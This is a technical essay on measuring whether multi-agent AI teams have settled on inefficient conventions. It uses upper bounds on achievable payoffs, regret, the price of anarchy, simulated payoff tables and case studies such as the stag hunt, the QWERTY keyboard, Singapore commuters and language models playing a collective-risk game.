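*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) shows that a full-sight bound can be far above the true optimum. Over six steps of DecTiger, the exact optimum is 10.38, but a controller that could see the tiger would open the treasure door at every step and earn 120. Measured against that bound, two agents playing perfectly would appear to get less than 9 per cent of what was possible. The gap is smaller in a problem where two agents try to meet on a small grid. Over seven steps, the exact optimum is 4.47 and the full-sight bound is 5.81, so perfect agents would appear to fall 23 per cent short.

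Their paper uses A*, a search method that extends the most promising incomplete solution first. Multi-agent A* builds a joint policy one decision at a time and gives each partial policy an optimistic estimate of the best score it could lead to. One version of the algorithm discards unpromising branches early to find a good policy quickly. Another computes an upper bound by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. The agents must rely on their own observations between those steps, so the bound is usually tighter than one that assumes they always know the true state, and it still takes little enough computation to use on long tasks.

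The task limit must lie between the best known policy and the tightest bound. In the box-pushing task below, two robots can push small boxes alone but need each other to move a large one:

| | Box pushing, 100 steps | Meeting on a grid, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −120.5 | 12.17 |
| Best known policy | 2,433.5 | 40.49 |
| Tightest upper bound | 2,453.4 | 47.21 |
| Full-sight bound | 2,628.1 | 48.81 |
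| Best policy's distance below the tightest bound | 0.8% | 14.2% |

For box pushing, the question is nearly settled, since no policy can beat the best known one by more than about 20 points. The full-sight bound allowed an improvement of almost 195. On the grid, the new bound is only slightly tighter than the full-sight bound and is still 6.72 points above the best known policy, which came from an older genetic algorithm. Koops and colleagues say their search has difficulty finding good policies for long grid tasks because those policies need actions that look poor in the short run. Some of the gap may therefore be room for improvement, but the bound cannot show how much.

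Both tasks have only two agents, but Oliehoek and colleagues obtained bounds for problems with hundreds of agents by dividing them into small pieces. In their main example, agents stand in a row of houses, with one more house than agents. At each step, an agent fights the fire at the house on its left or its right and sees whether that house has flames. Two agents at the same house put the fire out completely. Because fire can spread between neighbouring houses, what one agent does can eventually affect the whole row.

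The researchers cut the row into sections of at most five agents and solved each section separately, assuming that its neighbours would always give it the most helpful support possible. Under this assumption, an agent at a cut could fight fires on both sides at once. No section could do better in reality, so the sum of the sections' scores is an upper bound on the score for the whole row.

They used the bound to judge policies from transfer planning, a method that works for large teams but has no guarantee of quality. Scores in this task are penalties for burning houses. With up to 700 agents, the penalty was typically between 1.4 and 1.7 times the smallest penalty the bound allowed, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the team grew. Previously, the only bound had been a penalty of zero.

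At a ratio of 1.7, better policies might avoid anywhere from none to 41 per cent of the penalty. Oliehoek and colleagues do not determine where in that range the optimum lies. The bound may be optimistic, because in small versions of the problem that they solved exactly, assuming outside help at just one end of the row more than halved the penalty.

The same method produced a much clearer result for Aloha, a task in which neighbouring radio stations have to avoid transmitting at the same time. The ratio was 1.00 with 50 agents and 1.06 with 250. A developer with agents like these could stop looking for a better convention, because they could gain almost nothing from one.

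### Newer bounds and what they separate

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) compared trained agents with a near-optimal controller that had access to all their information. Each of four agents maintained one component of a machine and could inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The machine needed all four components to work in one version of the task and at least one in another.

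Across seven learning methods in which agents chose their actions separately, costs averaged 0.3 per cent above the controller's when every component was necessary and 10.3 per cent above when one was enough. With so much redundancy, the right action for each agent depends on which components the others are maintaining.

The researchers note that such a gap can come from limited information and control as well as from errors in learning. Some of their results for the version that needs only one working component help to tell these apart:

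| Method | What each decision uses | Expected cost | Above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal planner | All information, one controller | 50.41 | – |
| DDQN | All information, one controller | 50.81 | 0.8% |
| DCMAC | All information, separate choices | 53.83 | 6.8% |
| IACC-PS | Own component only | 53.58 | 6.3% |
| VDN-PS | Own component only | 58.18 | 15.4% |

DCMAC's agents had as much information as the single controller, so limited observation cannot explain their 6.8 per cent. In DCMAC's best run, the agents maintained only the second component, while the planner maintained the first and second. This looks like a convention, although the researchers did not report whether any one agent could have gained by changing its policy alone. The climbing game supports this reading. Agents have nothing to observe in it, yet DCMAC always settled on the reward of 7, while the two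 single-controller methods reached 11.

VDN-PS and IACC-PS both give each agent information about only its own component, so the task limit cannot explain the difference of 4.60 between their costs. At least that much of VDN-PS's shortfall was avoidable. The remaining 3.17 between IACC-PS and the benchmark could come from limited observation, the learning method or a convention.

Even the benchmark is uncertain. The planner's costs averaged 50.41, but its lower bound on any controller's costs was 43.67, and that bound is only approximate. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) offers two tighter ways to compute such bounds. An older method is often too optimistic because it assumes that the controller sees the true state one step late. The new methods take a reasonable amount of computation, and with them the planner that Bhustali and colleagues used closes the gap between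 its policy and its bound faster. They still assume a single controller, so in the warehouse even a perfect version would give 640 rather than 512.

*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) presents a method for calculating how likely a team is to lose a given amount of performance when its agents act on the information they actually have, compared with planning on all the team's information. The method outperformed other planners of the same type in a simulated fire-detection task, and a developer could use the calculated losses to decide when agents should communicate.

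More training cannot recover the part of a shortfall that comes from the task itself. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agents who lose access to team-wide information after training face a limit built into the task, whatever algorithm trained them. If agents can communicate freely and completely, the problem becomes one with a single controller, and the pooled bound becomes the task limit. A developer who adds a radio link before release therefore has to recalculate the limit, because the best convention without the link may be a poor one with it.

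### Quantum Frog: a better-trained team is not the limit

Developers often lack a useful upper bound and instead compare their agents with a team trained in a different way. In *Quantum Frog*, Mankarious (2026) did this with a game in which two frogs cross an eight-by-eight grid of traffic. The cars move only when the frogs act, and the team succeeds only if both frogs reach the far side. Both frogs can see the whole board, so limited observation does not affect their performance.

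In one version, each frog learned independently from its own reward. In the other, they shared a reward and trained with a common estimate of how well the team was doing. Mankarious ran each version from four random starting points, or seeds, and tested the results over 200 games at each level of traffic:

| Cars | Independent training: both cross | Joint training: both cross | Gap in percentage points |
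|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 75.0% | 32.0 |
| 2 | 24.4% | 58.5% | 34.1 |
| 3 | 16.6% | 41.5% | 24.9 |
| 4 | 11.8% | 27.0% | 15.2 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 29.0% | 23.0 |
| 6 | 6.2% | 17.0% | 10.8 |

Mankarious says that the gap narrows at both extremes, because independent frogs sometimes get across by luck in light traffic and even coordinated frogs usually fail in heavy traffic. The gap clearly narrows in heavy traffic, despite a rise at five cars. In light traffic it shrinks by only 2.1 points, and with one car the independent frogs' results had a standard deviation of 27.4 points across seeds. Four seeds are too few to establish such a small difference.

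With one car, the success rate of independent pairs ranged across seeds from 10.5 to 79 per cent of games, compared with 75 per cent for joint training. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best pair may not have been better than joint training, but it did about as well. Independent agents can therefore match jointly trained ones in this game, and the average gap of 32 points came from the policies that training happened to find rather than from a limit set by the task.

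The task limit is also higher than 75 per cent. The jointly trained frogs, like single frogs trained alone, learned to rush straight up the board. Waiting for cars to pass should work better, although Mankarious calls rushing the best strategy. A frog can predict exactly where each car will be, so with only one car on the board, it could wait a step whenever the car was about to block its path. It would lose 1 point for each wait, compared with 100 for a collision, and should succeed in nearly every game. One frog could make this change without the other's help, which suggests that the missing 25 percentage points are due mostly to incomplete learning rather than to a bad convention.

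The comparison was also uneven. The independent frogs trained for 200,000 steps with two slow cars, while the jointly trained frogs trained for 300,000 steps with four cars at mixed speeds and a different learning algorithm. Some of the gap may come from these differences rather than from the shared reward.

### The QWERTY keyboard

A similar problem arises in the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists were stuck with an inferior layout. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them, so neither could easily change alone. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy trials from the 1940s which suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of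 full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the Navy's report and found the trials unconvincing. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute after an average of 83 hours. Eighteen who had further training on QWERTY went from 29 to 37 after 158 hours. But the report didn't explain how the Navy had chosen either group, or show that they were equally able. It also measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hides some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited evidence that Dvorak himself had conducted the trials.

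They put more weight on Earle Strong's 1956 trial for the US government. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak layout. Strong then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. He concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias in turn.

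Even if the new layout were faster, it might not be worth adopting. Suppose a typist loses 100 hours of work to retraining. If the new layout is 40 per cent faster, she makes up the loss after 250 hours of typing. If it is 5 per cent faster, she needs 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work, or more than five years for someone who types an hour a day. A beginner has no old skill to replace, so the faster layout could be worth learning for her but not for an experienced typist.

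"Inferior" can therefore mean that a convention gives lower payoffs than another would if everyone started afresh, or that a population would gain by switching now, even after the cost of switching. David needs only the first meaning to argue that history can leave people with a worse standard. Liebowitz and Margolis later counted a case as a real economic failure only if people could have known about a better alternative and adopted it at a worthwhile cost.

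A developer can avoid much of this dispute by testing agents before release. Unlike the Navy, she can give two conventions the same amount of training on the same tasks and score them in the same way, with as many runs as her budget allows. Switching is also easier for her agents than for typists. She can load a new policy into all of them at once, so no agent has to switch alone, and the main work is another round of training. After release, customers and other companies' agents will start to adapt to the old convention, and each of them would have to do its own work to switch.

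## Welfare audits: comparing what a population earns with a benchmark

In a welfare audit, a developer compares what her agents earn with a benchmark, such as the payoff of another trained team or the best payoff the task allows. The audit should include the statistical error, because agents' scores vary between episodes. Many developers rely instead on checks that need no outside benchmark, but two common ones fail to flag agents that hunt hare in a stag hunt.

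### Regret is zero at a bad convention

Researchers often use regret to judge whether agents have finished learning. The largest regret of any agent, also known as the Nash gap, is zero when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt it takes these values:

| What both agents do | Each earns | Most that one could earn by changing alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 2.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
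| Always hunt hare | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always hunt stag | 4 | 4 | 0 |

As the agents drift from random play to hunting hare, they earn less but their regret falls to zero, so training would look successful on a chart of regret. Regret doesn't measure what the two agents could gain by switching together.

A positive value is still a useful sign that the agents have more to learn, but a value of zero is equally consistent with the best and worst conventions in a game.

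### Thresholds based on the agents' own scores

Testers also look for episodes in which agents do unusually badly. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold calculated from the same agents' scores. They set the threshold at two standard deviations below the mean to describe how robust their agents were, and at the 5th percentile to compare testing methods.

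Suppose two hare hunters average 50 points over 25 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3. The first rule sets the threshold at 44, so nearly every episode passes, even though a pair of stag hunters would average 100. On this measure, Gross and colleagues' agents failed in at most 5.6 per cent of episodes, which shows only that the agents seldom scored far below their own average.

Their results on a task called Simple Spread illustrate the problem. Agents in this task have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Two agents that shared a neural network averaged about −193 after 10 million steps of training and −57 after 100 million. The 5th-percentile rule counted 5 per cent of episodes as failures in both cases, because it set each threshold from the scores of the policy under test. Two agents with separate networks averaged about −35, so a better average than −57 was possible.

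Gross and colleagues use these thresholds to evaluate a testing method called DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total reward it can expect after taking a given action. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total, so a large difference may mean they are about to miscoordinate. DisQ takes each agent's highest Q-value in a possible starting state and sums the absolute differences between all pairs of agents. The tester runs an episode from that state only if this sum, called the Q-value gap, exceeds the 90th percentile of the gaps in 25 calibration episodes.

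DisQ often made testing more efficient. In a task where one agent has to tell another which landmark to go to, agents with a shared network failed in 5 per cent of episodes under random testing. Combining DisQ with a genetic search for difficult starting positions raised this to 18 per cent. The method didn't help everywhere. In a game about fighting zombies, 63 to 85 per cent of failures, depending on how the agents were trained, occurred in episodes with no Q-value gap.

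A dominated convention doesn't necessarily produce a gap either. Two agents that always hunt hare both learn to expect a payoff of 2 per round, so their Q-values agree as closely as those of two stag hunters. The threshold for the gap also comes from the agents, so about a tenth of starting states exceed it regardless of how good the convention is. DisQ can direct a tester to situations that a team handles worse than usual, but it doesn't assess whether the team's usual performance is good.

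### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a standard game-theoretic measure of how much a group can lose by settling on a poor equilibrium. It is the highest total payoff any joint policy could achieve, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the best total is 8 and the total when everyone hunts hare is 4, so the price of anarchy is 2.

The price of anarchy is a property of the game, so it is 2 even if the agents have learned to hunt stag. To audit her own agents, the developer needs to divide the best possible total by the total they earn, which gives 1 for stag hunters and 2 for hare hunters. The price of anarchy can also be much larger. If a shared stag were worth 400 to each hunter instead of 4, hunting hare would still be an equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter would still get nothing, and the price of anarchy would be 200.

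In some kinds of game, however, equilibrium play guarantees a reasonable result. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows how to calculate such a guarantee for an auction from the bids alone. An auction is efficient if the items go to the bidders who value them most, which an outsider can't check directly because bidders keep their valuations private.

The argument is easiest to follow in an auction for one item where the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose a bidder values the item highly but rarely wins it. If her rivals usually bid low, she could win cheaply by bidding more, so she would not be in equilibrium. In equilibrium, her rivals must therefore be bidding high, so the seller collects a lot of money, which also counts towards total welfare. The total can't be very low, because either the bidder or the seller must be doing well.

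To turn this into a number, Hoy and colleagues take the average of the highest bid that a bidder faces from her rivals, using the bidder for whom it is largest, and divide it by the average winning bid. If the result is μ, then:

optimal welfare ÷ actual welfare ≤ μ / (1 − e^−μ)

In this auction μ is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1.58 and welfare is at least 63 per cent of the optimum whatever the bids. If μ computed from the bids is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.27 and the guarantee rises to 79 per cent. For more complicated auctions, μ compares the prices at which bidders could have won more to the revenue the seller collected.

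Hoy and colleagues applied the method to a week of advertising auctions for each of eleven search phrases on Microsoft's Bing. Theory alone gives no guarantee for auctions with these rules. Using the data, they could guarantee between 78 and 83 per cent of the optimum for nine phrases, but only 51 and 32 per cent for the other two. The paper's average of about 80 per cent is right for those nine phrases, but the average for all eleven is 73 per cent. These are minimum figures, so even the auctions with the 32 per cent guarantee may have been quite efficient.

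The guarantee depends on the bidders being in equilibrium, so it would not cover agents that merely follow a habit, like the pricing algorithms Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained. A developer who set her agents' rewards does not need to infer them from behaviour, but the method could be useful to the operator of a marketplace where agents bid for many different customers.

### Commuters in Singapore

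Computer scientists first developed the price of anarchy for networks, with road traffic as the main example. Each driver takes the route that is fastest for her and slows down the other drivers on it. If delays grow linearly with traffic, total travel time in equilibrium is never more than 4/3 times the optimum. With a delay formula that traffic engineers consider more realistic, total travel time can reach 2.151 times the optimum.

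In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) compared these figures with students' real morning journeys to school in Singapore. Their data covered 15,875 students, who carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds for up to four days.

Calculating the best possible traffic pattern would have required knowing where everyone in the city was going and how each road responds to traffic. Instead, the study divided students' actual travel times by Google's route planner estimates for the same journeys in ideal conditions. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars.

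The denominator leaves out all congestion. Even a perfect traffic controller could not give every commuter an empty road, so the true optimum is slower than these ideal journeys, and 1.34 is an upper bound on the inefficiency. Better coordination could have cut total travel time by at most 25 per cent and might not have cut it at all. An audit that compares agents with a controller who sees everything has the same weakness.

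Monnot and colleagues counted all congestion because the price of anarchy can be close to 1 even when everyone has a terrible journey. This happens when roads are nearly gridlocked and even a perfect controller can do little. Their ratio, the "stress of catastrophe", would be high in that case, which could help a city decide whether it has too many cars. But the ratio combines unavoidable losses with losses due to a convention, and a developer deciding whether to retrain her agents needs to separate the two.

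The researchers also estimated regret. They grouped students who lived in the same neighbourhood, left within the same 20 minutes, used the same type of transport and went to the same school, then compared each student with the fastest in the group. The median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean about 6 minutes, on journeys that averaged about 29 minutes. These figures exclude the fastest student in each group, who has no regret by definition, so the median for all students was lower. But the figures don't account for faster routes that nobody in the group used.

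Most students had settled into a routine. Among those who used the same means of transport every day, 94 per cent also took the same route. Some of them could apparently have saved time by copying a neighbour, so if they cared only about speed, their routine was not an equilibrium. But Monnot and colleagues point out that students may prefer a route that is cheaper or better air-conditioned, or one they can share with friends. An audit can find regret where there is none if it measures something other than what the agents are trying to achieve.

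### Estimating a payoff table by simulation

A developer can run her agents in any combination she likes, which a traffic researcher cannot do with drivers. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulations to estimate a payoff table for a game too complicated to write down. The analyst chooses a few policies for each agent, perhaps from separate training runs. She simulates every combination of them many times, records each agent's average payoff, then analyses the table as if it were a small matrix game.

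Small errors in the table can create or remove equilibria, so the analyst needs to know how accurate it is. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, assume that every entry is within ε of its true value. Regret is the difference between two entries, so its estimate can be off by up to 2ε. If the analyst lists every combination with an estimated regret of 2ε or less, her list will include every true equilibrium. Anything else on the list has a true regret of at most 4ε.

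In *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extend the guarantee to other properties, including welfare. The highest average payoff in the estimated table is within ε of the true highest average. The combination that appears best is at most 2ε worse than the true best.

The number of times she has to simulate each combination is at most:

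*m* = *c*² ln(2*G*/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *c* is the range within which payoffs can vary, *G* is the number of payoffs in the table, and δ is the risk she accepts that at least one estimate is off by more than ε. Halving ε takes four times as many simulations. A larger table needs only slightly more simulations per combination, because *G* appears only inside a logarithm, but it has many more combinations to simulate.

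Suppose an analyst wants to confirm that stag is an equilibrium when single-episode payoffs vary over a range of 10. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses only 1 on average. The estimate of that loss could be too low by 2ε, and she has to allow another 2ε for error when she interprets it, so 4ε must be less than 1. With ε at 0.2 and a 5 per cent risk of error, the formula gives:

| Agents | Policies for each | Combinations | Simulations of each | Total simulations |
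|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7,211 | 28,844 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 11,234 | 1.1 million |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 21,015 | 2.1 billion |

She often needs far fewer simulations. The formula assumes that payoffs vary as much as their range permits. If their standard deviation is only 1, another formula in the same paper requires only 481 simulations instead of 7,211. Cousins and colleagues also give an algorithm that stops simulating a combination once its estimates are accurate enough. And if the five agents are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them follows which policy, so there are only 2,002 combinations instead of 100,000.

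The guarantee covers only some measures of welfare. Cousins and colleagues consider power means, which raise each payoff to some power, average the results and take the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average, and a power of 0 gives the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the payoffs. As the power falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the payoff of the worst-off agent. The guarantee holds for negative powers and for powers of 1 or more, but it fails when the power is at least 0 and less than 1.

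The geometric mean can magnify estimation errors when a payoff is close to zero. Suppose two agents earn 1 and 0, which gives a geometric mean of 0. If the analyst estimates the second payoff as 0.01, she gets a geometric mean of 0.1, so the error in the mean is ten times the error in the payoff. With an estimate of 0.0001, she gets 0.01, and the error in the mean is a hundred times the error in the payoff. More simulations would still improve the estimate, but no fixed multiple of ε limits the error in the mean. An auditor who wants to take fairness into account can report the worst-off agent's payoff instead.

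A payoff table is especially useful for finding dominated conventions because it can contain several equilibria. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that a single equilibrium is not enough to estimate the price of anarchy. But the table includes only the policies that the analyst put into it. If all her training runs ended in hare hunting, the table would contain only that convention, even if a better one existed.

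### A collective-risk game with a known optimum

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, audited five language models in a game simple enough to solve exactly. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they all choose at the same time whether to pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then see what everyone paid. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a disaster occurs with probability *p* and wipes out everything they have left. Players never get their contributions back.

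A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 a round. If everybody pays it, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. The two are equal when *p* is one half:

| Risk of disaster | Each expects if nobody pays | Each keeps if all pay 20 | Gain to one player who stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | +16 |
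| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | −16 |

Paying nothing is an equilibrium at every risk level below 1, because one player can't reach the target alone. When the risk is above one half, paying the fair share is also an equilibrium, and a much better one. The game is then like a stag hunt, and a group that pays nothing is in a Pareto-dominated convention. When the risk is below one half, paying nothing is the best outcome, and paying the fair share is not an equilibrium.

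The optimum is an unusually good benchmark. Players have all the information they need to achieve it, and it is an equilibrium at every risk level, so neither the task nor their incentives force them to earn less.

### How the five models lost

The researchers filled all six seats with copies of the same model and ran ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff | Share of the optimum lost |
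|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | – | 25.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 80% |

They treated each game as a single observation because six players who share a history are not independent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share lost was 77 to 84 per cent for Grok, 21 to 28 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and narrower for the other models. They also calculated expected payoffs instead of counting actual disasters. They had used the same ten random draws in every condition, and by chance these produced 96 disasters in the 143 games that missed the target, compared with the 69 or so implied by the risk levels. Actual payoffs would therefore have made models that missed the target look worse than they were.

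Huynh and colleagues divide each model's loss into three parts. Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna lost most by paying when the risk was low and the target was not worth reaching. At a risk of 0.1, for example, players in Gemini's groups paid their fair share and kept 20 each, when they could have expected 36 by paying nothing. Overpayment accounted for 73 per cent of Grok's loss. Its groups typically reached the target of 120 in the seventh round, and then each player paid another 13 units.

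Missing the target when the risk was one half or more accounted for 55 per cent of Qwen's shortfall. Its players paid 2 units almost every time in the first nine rounds, but 95 per cent of them paid nothing in the last. Every group would have succeeded if its players had repeated their previous move. Most of the remaining shortfall came from paying when the risk was low. GPT-5.6 Luna also sometimes fell short at the end, and it missed the target in 23 of its 100 games with a positive risk.

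A success rate would not have shown most of this. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's players kept four times as much as Grok's.

No model's losses came from settling on the dominated convention, in which nobody pays although the risk is high. Two models earned even less than that convention yields. At a risk of 0.9, players who pay nothing can expect to keep 4 units, while Qwen's players could expect about 2.2 and Grok's kept about 1.8. A population can therefore fall far short of a correct benchmark without having settled on a bad convention.

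### Why the fair share was a habit

Except for Grok, each model contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk level. Average contributions at risks above one half differed from those at risks below it by at most 0.2 units. In the original 2008 experiment, by contrast, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 0.9 and never when it was 0.1.

Constant payments can't be an equilibrium at every risk level, because the equilibria change at a risk of one half. If a group pays the fair share at a risk of 0.1, any player who stopped paying would raise her expected payoff from 20 to 36. Her regret is 16, so the group is paying out of habit. At a risk of 0.9, the same habit happens to match the best convention. An audit only at 0.9 would have missed the problem, because it would have found that Gemini lost nothing and had no regret.

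This calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff. A very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40, and a group of such players would be in equilibrium when they paid the fair share. To rule this out, Huynh and colleagues looked at two situations in which paying can't help. Either the game has no risk of disaster, or the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer do so.

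For the settled games, they put one model with five scripted partners. Partners who always pay 4 reach the target on their own, and partners who always pay nothing make it impossible to reach. The model didn't know that its partners were scripted, so it might reasonably have paid something early on to find out how they would respond. It had no such reason once the outcome was settled. The table shows the average number of units each model paid:

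| Model | No risk | No risk, told that only its own cash matters | After the target was out of reach | After the target was met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Caution can't explain why four models paid when there was no risk. The original prompt was partly responsible, because it included the statement that the group "must" reach the target but didn't specify the players' goal. Neutral wording made little difference by itself, but when the researchers added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk, though they still paid about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. With this addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at low risk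 than at high risk, averaging 7.7 units at 0.1 and 20.1 at 0.9.

The prompt also included an average of 2 units per player per round, which might have suggested the fair share. Removing this hint did not lower any model's payments. Qwen's payments rose from about 18 units to 35, and it began to reach the target every time, but it paid so much that its expected payoff fell by half.

Grok and Qwen kept contributing large amounts after the outcome was settled. Poor arithmetic could explain some of this, since the prompt listed past contributions without giving a total. But a model could add them up. In games among copies of Claude, 89 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round if the pool was already full, compared with 12 per cent if it wasn't.

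With scripted partners, the researchers could also test directly whether a model made best replies, by checking all 59,049 sequences of moves open to it. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply was the fair share. They did respond to their partners. When partners paid fixed amounts, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in how much each model paid, except for Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent, but it would have explained half for a player who always made the best reply.

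When asked in separate calls which plan would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their payments in the game stayed almost the same. Lack of understanding therefore doesn't fully explain this habit. Moving such a group to the fair-share convention would gain nothing at high risk, where its members already pay the right amount. At low risk they would have to learn to stop paying, and each could gain by stopping even if the others kept paying.

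## Searching for a better convention

When a population earns less than its benchmark, a developer can prove that the convention is the cause by finding a better one. She needs a witness, which is an actual joint policy, shown to be stable, that gives every agent at least as much as the current convention and at least one agent more. One witness is enough to prove that the convention is Pareto-dominated, no matter how she found it. A search that finds no witness doesn't rule out a better convention, because it may have missed one. To rule one out, she needs a tight upper bound on the task limit or a complete list of the possible policies.

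### Checking a candidate

The two warehouse robots that always go to bay A collect 400 parcels in 1,000 rounds. The developer suspects that they would collect more if they followed their sensors. She runs both policies in the real environment, and the robots that follow their sensors collect about 512. The standard error of the difference is about 22 parcels, so a gap of 112 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

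She then tests whether the candidate is stable by freezing one robot's policy and training the other against it. If the robot in training goes back to bay A while the partner follows its own sensor, the score falls to 320, so it has no reason to switch. With its partner frozen, the robot faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which is usually much easier than learning together. A profitable deviation would disprove stability, but the robot may fail to find one only because it didn't train for long enough. For example, the single brief price cut described earlier was too weak a test of the pricing algorithms. The deviating agent should therefore train for about as long as the original agents did, and from several starting points.

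If the agents have separate payoffs, she has to make both comparisons for each agent, because an average can hide one agent's loss. With 20 agents and a 5 per cent error rate on each comparison, she should expect about one false alarm even if no agent loses, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

If the agents share a reward and have finitely many policies, any joint policy that scores higher than the convention shows that a better equilibrium exists, even if that policy is itself unstable. She can start from that policy and let the agents improve it one at a time. Each change raises the shared reward, so the agents never return to an earlier policy and must eventually stop at an equilibrium at least as good as the policy she started from. The argument fails when the agents have separate payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same procedure leads from mutual cooperation to mutual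 defection.

A stable candidate can still be sensitive to a partner's mistakes. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion in a stag hunt where a hare is worth 2 whatever the partner does. The least risk-averse agents settled on stag and earned about 60 as a team, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When the paper tested them with disturbed partner behaviour, the stag hunters lost a much larger share of their earnings than the hare hunters. Stag can still earn more despite that larger loss. If a partner hunts hare by mistake a quarter of the time, a stag hunter averages 3 instead of 4, which is still more than 2. The partner would have to make mistakes in half of all rounds for hare to earn as much as stag, so a developer should compare actual payoffs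 at the error rate she expects after release.

### Training again from new starting points

The simplest way to look for a candidate is to repeat the training from new random starts. If a share *p* of starts leads to the better convention, the chance that *N* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| Share of starts that succeed | Chance that 10 runs all miss | Chance that 100 runs all miss | Runs needed for a 95% chance of success |
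|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 4% | Almost zero | 10 |
| 2% | 82% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the 27 per cent share for ordinary policy gradient in their stag hunt. Adding a term that accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns raised the share to 43 per cent, so six runs would be enough. They recommend phasing out the extra term once the agents are close to the target equilibrium, because it can otherwise hold them at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

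A developer can use the same formula to work out how much to conclude from failure. If *N* runs have all missed, she can set (1 − *p*)^*N* to 0.05 and solve for the largest *p* that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time. For large *N* the answer is roughly 3/*N*. After 100 failures, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 per cent of starts lead to a better convention. Many experiments use far fewer runs. Christianos and colleagues, for example, trained each method from five seeds, and five failures are compatible with a share as high as 45 per cent.

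This bound applies only to one training procedure. A hundred runs will usually miss a convention that attracts one start in 10,000, so their failure to find a better convention doesn't show that none exists. The starts must also differ in ways that affect which convention the agents learn. A new seed changes a neural network's weights, but most new networks still choose almost at random. Nearly every run of the stag hunt would therefore begin near the same point and end at hare, so running a hundred seeds may be little more informative than running one. The developer can vary the starts more by first training each agent against a partner with a fixed, randomly chosen policy.

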